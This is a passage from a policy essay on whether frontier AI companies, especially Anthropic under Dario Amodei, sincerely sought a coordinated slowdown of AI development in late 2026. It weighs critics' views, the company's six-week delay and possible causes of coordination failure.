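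Amodei replies that the prize is easier to divide than it looks. ABC News reports that he would begin with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. He argues that a country loses relatively little strategic advantage by going from extremely fast to somewhat fast. That may be true if both sides slow down equally, but the side that is ahead would want the other to believe it even if it were false.

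### Was it only talk?

Within days, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* asked whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Karpf (2026) develops this suspicion more fully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but points out that Amodei's company was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf argues that the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself, whether or not Amodei was sincere. CA23 judges Anthropic by its conduct and concludes that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control.

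On 12 September these critics had a strong case, since a company gives up nothing by praising an essay. By December the companies had given up a little. Anthropic was moving some of its most senior capability researchers to other work, which a company that cared only about winning would be slow to do. Amodei also said that no incident had forced the delay. But he had written in September that slowing down might greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two, and the six-week delay is only about 6 to 12% of that. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic imposes on itself. A company would behave this way whether it feared being overtaken or mainly wanted to slow its rivals.

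The details of the proposed law are more informative, because they show what Amodei is willing to let others do to his company. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that it would let states go further and would not shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company that only wanted protection from new competitors would probably have asked for the opposite on all three points. Limiting the pace of development at the frontier could still protect the companies already there from one another, and the leader would gain the most.

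A more sympathetic view is that a few months is too short to judge. Twelve weeks passed between Amodei's first essay and his December remarks. The models released in November may have been largely complete before the essay appeared, so their release would be little evidence of whether anyone slowed down afterwards. Arms control has often taken far longer. The United States proposed a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles in 1981, and the treaty came six years later. But the companies do not have six years if Amodei is right about what a swarm could do within a year.

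### What one case can reveal

The September statements nearly removed one possible cause of coordination failure, doubt about whether rivals would publicly favour a slower pace. Twelve weeks later there was still no joint limit. If that is long enough to judge, this doubt was not the main obstacle, and a tool that only helped leaders discover they agreed would have achieved little more than Amodei's essay did. Nothing removed the separate doubt about whether rivals meant what they said.

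This case does not show which of the remaining causes held the companies back. Slow monitoring, promises without penalties, antitrust law, investors' hopes, the White House's resistance and fear of China were all present throughout, so any one of them might have been responsible, or several might each have been sufficient. There is also no otherwise identical industry with different antitrust law to compare this one with.

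The main cause of coordination failure may also differ between the two races. The American government has the power to limit its companies and has already taken models off the market, but it lacks the will to impose a limit. No authority could enforce one on both the United States and China. Because Amodei insists on including China, any obstacle to an agreement with Beijing also becomes a reason for American companies not to pause.

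Later events could help distinguish between some of the causes. If the companies still set no limit after Congress or the regulators allowed them to coordinate, antitrust law was not the main obstacle. If evaluators at all four companies published prompt reports on pace and the companies then slowed down, poor monitoring was probably the main obstacle. A federal speed limit that ended the domestic race would suggest that the obstacle was either weak promises or the gains from racing, but would not show which. The first evidence may come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start training its next model or extend the delay, and its rivals must decide whether to use the time to catch up.
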